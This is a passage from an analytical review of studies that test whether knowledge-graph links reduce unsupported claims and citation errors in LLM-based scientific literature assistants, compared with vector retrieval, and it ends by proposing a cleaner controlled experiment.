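Huang and colleagues tested the Large Knowledge Model, the graph of 1.4 billion claims extracted from papers, on a task closer to a literature review. They had GPT-4o write long answers to 208 scientific questions from the ScholarQABench benchmark. For each question, the program searched for papers, reranked them and gave GPT-4o the top ten. In one version, GPT-4o also received the reasoning graphs of the top three papers, which set out how each paper's premises lead to its conclusions. An automatic evaluator then checked the citations.

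| Questions and writer's input | Citation precision | Citation recall | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, papers only | 52.2% | 54.6% | 53.4% |
| 100 questions, papers and graphs | 57.2% | 60.3% | 58.7% |
| 108 questions, papers only | 55.0% | 57.7% | 56.3% |
| 108 questions, papers and graphs | 59.8% | 63.1% | 61.4% |

Citation F1 rose by 5.3 points on the first set and 5.1 on the second. Precision and recall both improved, so the gain didn't come just from citing less. Better search can't explain it either, because the papers were the same. This experiment is the best evidence in this section that explicit reasoning links can improve the support for written claims.

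However, the graphs also gave the writer more text about the three most relevant papers, in short, self-contained statements that are easier to cite accurately than a long passage. An ordinary summary of the same papers, equally long but without links, might have helped just as much. Huang and colleagues didn't test one, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the links from the effect of a good summary.

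The writer also didn't follow links. It read each graph whole and could still make claims that the graph didn't support. Even with the graphs, about 40% of citations failed the evaluator's check. GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger writer might make fewer mistakes with or without the graphs.

Without the graphs, the system scored slightly below a commercial search service with the same reranking step, which reached a citation F1 of 53.5% and 57.9% on the two sets. With the graphs, the system scored 5.2 and 3.5 points higher than that service.

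### Twice the evidence, in a worse order

Huang and colleagues also tested their system on SciFact-Open, a benchmark of 279 scientific claims in which the task is to find papers that support or contradict each claim. With 50 papers per claim, the system found 818 relevant pairs of claim and paper, while the search method released with the benchmark found 443.

| Measure | Benchmark's search method | Large Knowledge Model |
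|---|---|---|
| Share of known supporting papers found | 34.4% | 75.8% |
| Share of known contradicting papers found | 47.4% | 67.8% |
| Claims with at least one relevant paper found | 89.7% | 85.3% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.717 | 0.536 |

Finding more contradicting papers is especially useful, since an agent that never sees them will tend to write too confidently. The last two rows are less favourable. Mean reciprocal rank gives a claim 1 point if the first relevant paper is at the top of the list, a half if it is second, a third if it is third, and averages the results. The system's lower score means that a reader typically has to go further down the list to find a relevant paper. Reranking raised the score only to 0.571. Although the system collected much more evidence overall, it found nothing relevant for about 15% of the claims, compared with 10% for the older method.

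The totals depend on how Huang and colleagues decided which papers were relevant. Human annotators had labelled 460 pairs, but they had not examined many of the papers that the new system could return, and counting all of those as errors would have been unfair. The researchers therefore pooled the papers that the two systems returned and had two models judge them, one from DeepSeek and one built for checking scientific claims. They added a pair only if both models accepted it, and human labels always took precedence. This raised the number of known pairs to 1,125, of which the models supplied 665 (59%).

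Requiring agreement is a sensible precaution, but a DeepSeek model also extracted the graph's claims, and related models may misread a paper in the same way. A separate result for the 460 human-labelled pairs would have been a useful check, but Huang and colleagues don't give one. The reference set probably lacks relevant papers that neither system returned, so the shares in the table are likely to be too high for both. The new system searched its own live collection, which may have given it more relevant papers to find.

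Links again played little part. The system finds claims through embeddings and keywords, and links help only after an agent has found a claim and is looking for its premises. The result supports indexing papers by their claims, which is a form of vector retrieval with better chunks.

Compared with no retrieval, the same system improved GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.3 points on chemistry questions, 4.2 on biomedical questions and 14.7 on college-level science problems. The commercial search service achieved most of these gains, and the claim graph's lead over it was 1.3, 0.2 and 2.3 points, respectively. The 0.2-point lead amounts to one question out of 500.

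### Two assistants for scientific papers

Two smaller studies tested graph and vector search in assistants built for reading papers. *Enhancing Scientific Literature Chatbots with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ghanadian, Kamali and Tekieh, 2026) compared the methods at Health Canada, where scientists review research on pesticides. GPT-4o-mini wrote 500 questions about single papers and 60 about a larger collection, and human reviewers removed the faulty ones. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the answers, and the table gives their average faithfulness.

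| Retrieval | Single paper | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | 84.1% | 83.0% |
| Graph | 78.5% | 76.1% |
| Both | 84.5% | 83.4% |

For questions about the collection, about 24% of the claims in a typical answer from the graph system lacked support, compared with 17% for vector retrieval. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The graph system worked mainly from extracted triples, up to ten per passage. As with Han and colleagues' results for triples alone, the likely reason is that a model given only a few bare triples has to fill in the rest of the explanation itself.

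Ghanadian and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, but the combination beat vector retrieval by only 0.4 points. They also describe the graph's answers as more logically coherent but report no measurement of coherence. It is unclear who or what judged faithfulness. Faithfulness scores also can't detect extraction errors, because an answer that repeats such an error is still faithful to the retrieved triple.

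*Open-Source Agentic Hybrid RAG Framework for Scientific Literature Review* (Nagori, Casonatto and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that chooses between two sources for each question. A graph stores each paper's authors, year, keywords and citations, and a vector index stores the full text. The test had only 40 questions, 20 for each source. The graph questions were mostly simple lookups, such as finding the year a paper came out.

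The comparison system ran a vector search over both sources for every question and merged the results. After extra training of the model that writes its answers, the assistant scored 0.24 higher than the comparison system on faithfulness for the full-text questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.03 lower for the graph questions. Before that training, it scored 0.22 lower than the comparison system on the graph questions.

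So the improvement in faithfulness came entirely from the questions that did not use the graph. Choosing the right source seems to help, but Nagori and colleagues never compare graph and vector retrieval on the same questions. They also don't name the model that scored the answers. They estimated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 20 questions from the same 40, which can't show how the assistant would do on the questions researchers ask in practice.

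Some results favour graph retrieval. *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about advertising. Replacing its ordinary retrieval with graph retrieval lowered the hallucination rate from 0.77% to 0.30% with DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 0.57% to 0.23% with GPT-5.2. Training had at least as large an effect. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, reached 0.17% with ordinary retrieval after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for keeping to the evidence. With graph retrieval, the trained model's rate was only slightly lower, at 0.13%.

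### Switching the links off

A better way to isolate the effect of links is to remove them from a working system. *PAGE-RAG* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about long documents. Removing explicit paths and hints about structure lowered its accuracy from 90.1% to 87.9%, and from 94.1% to 89.7% on the answerable questions for which it had used paths.

Saouda, Bale and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, used a graph of causes and effects only to choose passages. They report a gain of six percentage points over retrieval by embeddings alone. The model that wrote the answers was not given the graph, so the gain can't have come from having a neat list of relations in its input. Both results suggest that links have a modest benefit of their own, but they concern the quality of answers, not the number of unsupported claims.

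In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) had an agent answer 30 multi-step questions from a graph and recorded which entities it visited and which it cited. They excluded five questions that the model could answer from memory, then ran the agent again on graphs altered separately for each question.

| Change to the graph | Correct answers out of 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
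| Remove the cited entities | 9 |
| Remove equally many others at random | 21 |
| Keep only the cited entities | 17 |

As a control, other material was removed at random, and this did no harm, so the drop from 19 to 9 correct answers came from losing the cited evidence. The agent still got nine questions right without the evidence it had cited, so it did not need that evidence to answer them.

Two stricter versions of the agent had to show that they had visited or validated what they cited. When they could use only the entities they had originally cited, their scores fell from 20 to 7 and from 18 to 6. When the researchers restored the rest of the graph but still hid the text attached to the other entities, the scores recovered to 15 and 16. The agents therefore used something in the surrounding graph that they didn't cite, possibly the links or the short descriptions of the entities, which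 remained visible. The experiment's method is more useful than its scores, because each of the 25 questions is worth four percentage points and the graph started from the benchmark's own annotated evidence.

### A cleaner experiment

None of these studies changes only the links while keeping the papers, the token budget and how often the system declines to answer the same. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Two copies of the same agent would search the same collection of papers with the same instructions and token budget. Both could search by meaning, open any paper, and use a tool that lists ten items connected to the one they are reading, with a passage from a paper for each.

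The tool would list recorded links for one copy and the ten nearest items by embedding for the other, in the same format and at the same length. Both agents would then have the same tools and the same amount to read, which would remove the main problems with the Newcastle study and the test of reasoning graphs. A third copy could get links shuffled at random. If it did as well as the first, the benefit would be from the extra passages rather than the relations.

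Abstention needs more care, because telling both agents to refuse when unsure doesn't make them refuse equally often. A researcher can describe each agent by two numbers, its coverage and its risk:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{questions attempted}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{questions attempted}}$$

In the Newcastle study, the agent with vector search answered 28% of the questions, and 59% of its answers were wrong. The agent with graph tools answered 65%, and 57% of its answers were wrong. To compare them fairly, the researcher would have each agent rate its confidence in every answer, then count only the most confident answers so that both agents had answered the same share of questions. The vector agent gave 142 answers, 84 of them wrong. If 80 of the graph agent's 142 most confident answers were correct, it would have made 62 errors,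 and the graph would have reduced hallucination. If only 50 were correct, it would have made 92 errors. The published counts are compatible with both outcomes.

The agents should write short reports as well as single answers, since a correct answer can hide an unsupported step. Reviewers who don't know which agent wrote a report would need to check every claim against the original paper instead of the triples, so that extraction errors count against the graph. They would keep separate counts of invented references, citations that don't support their sentence, invented links, and false conclusions from true facts.

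The experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of unsupported claims from 20% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 900 independent claims per agent. But claims in the same report tend to be right or wrong together. With 20 claims per report and a correlation of 0.1 between them, each agent would need about 2,600 claims, or 130 reports. Giving both agents the same questions would probably reduce the number of reports needed somewhat.

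The questions should rely on papers published after the model's training, so that it can't answer from memory, and some should have no answer in the collection. They should also require different numbers of reasoning steps, for example two, five and ten. If links prevent drift in long reasoning, the difference between the two agents should be small at two steps and grow with the number of steps.
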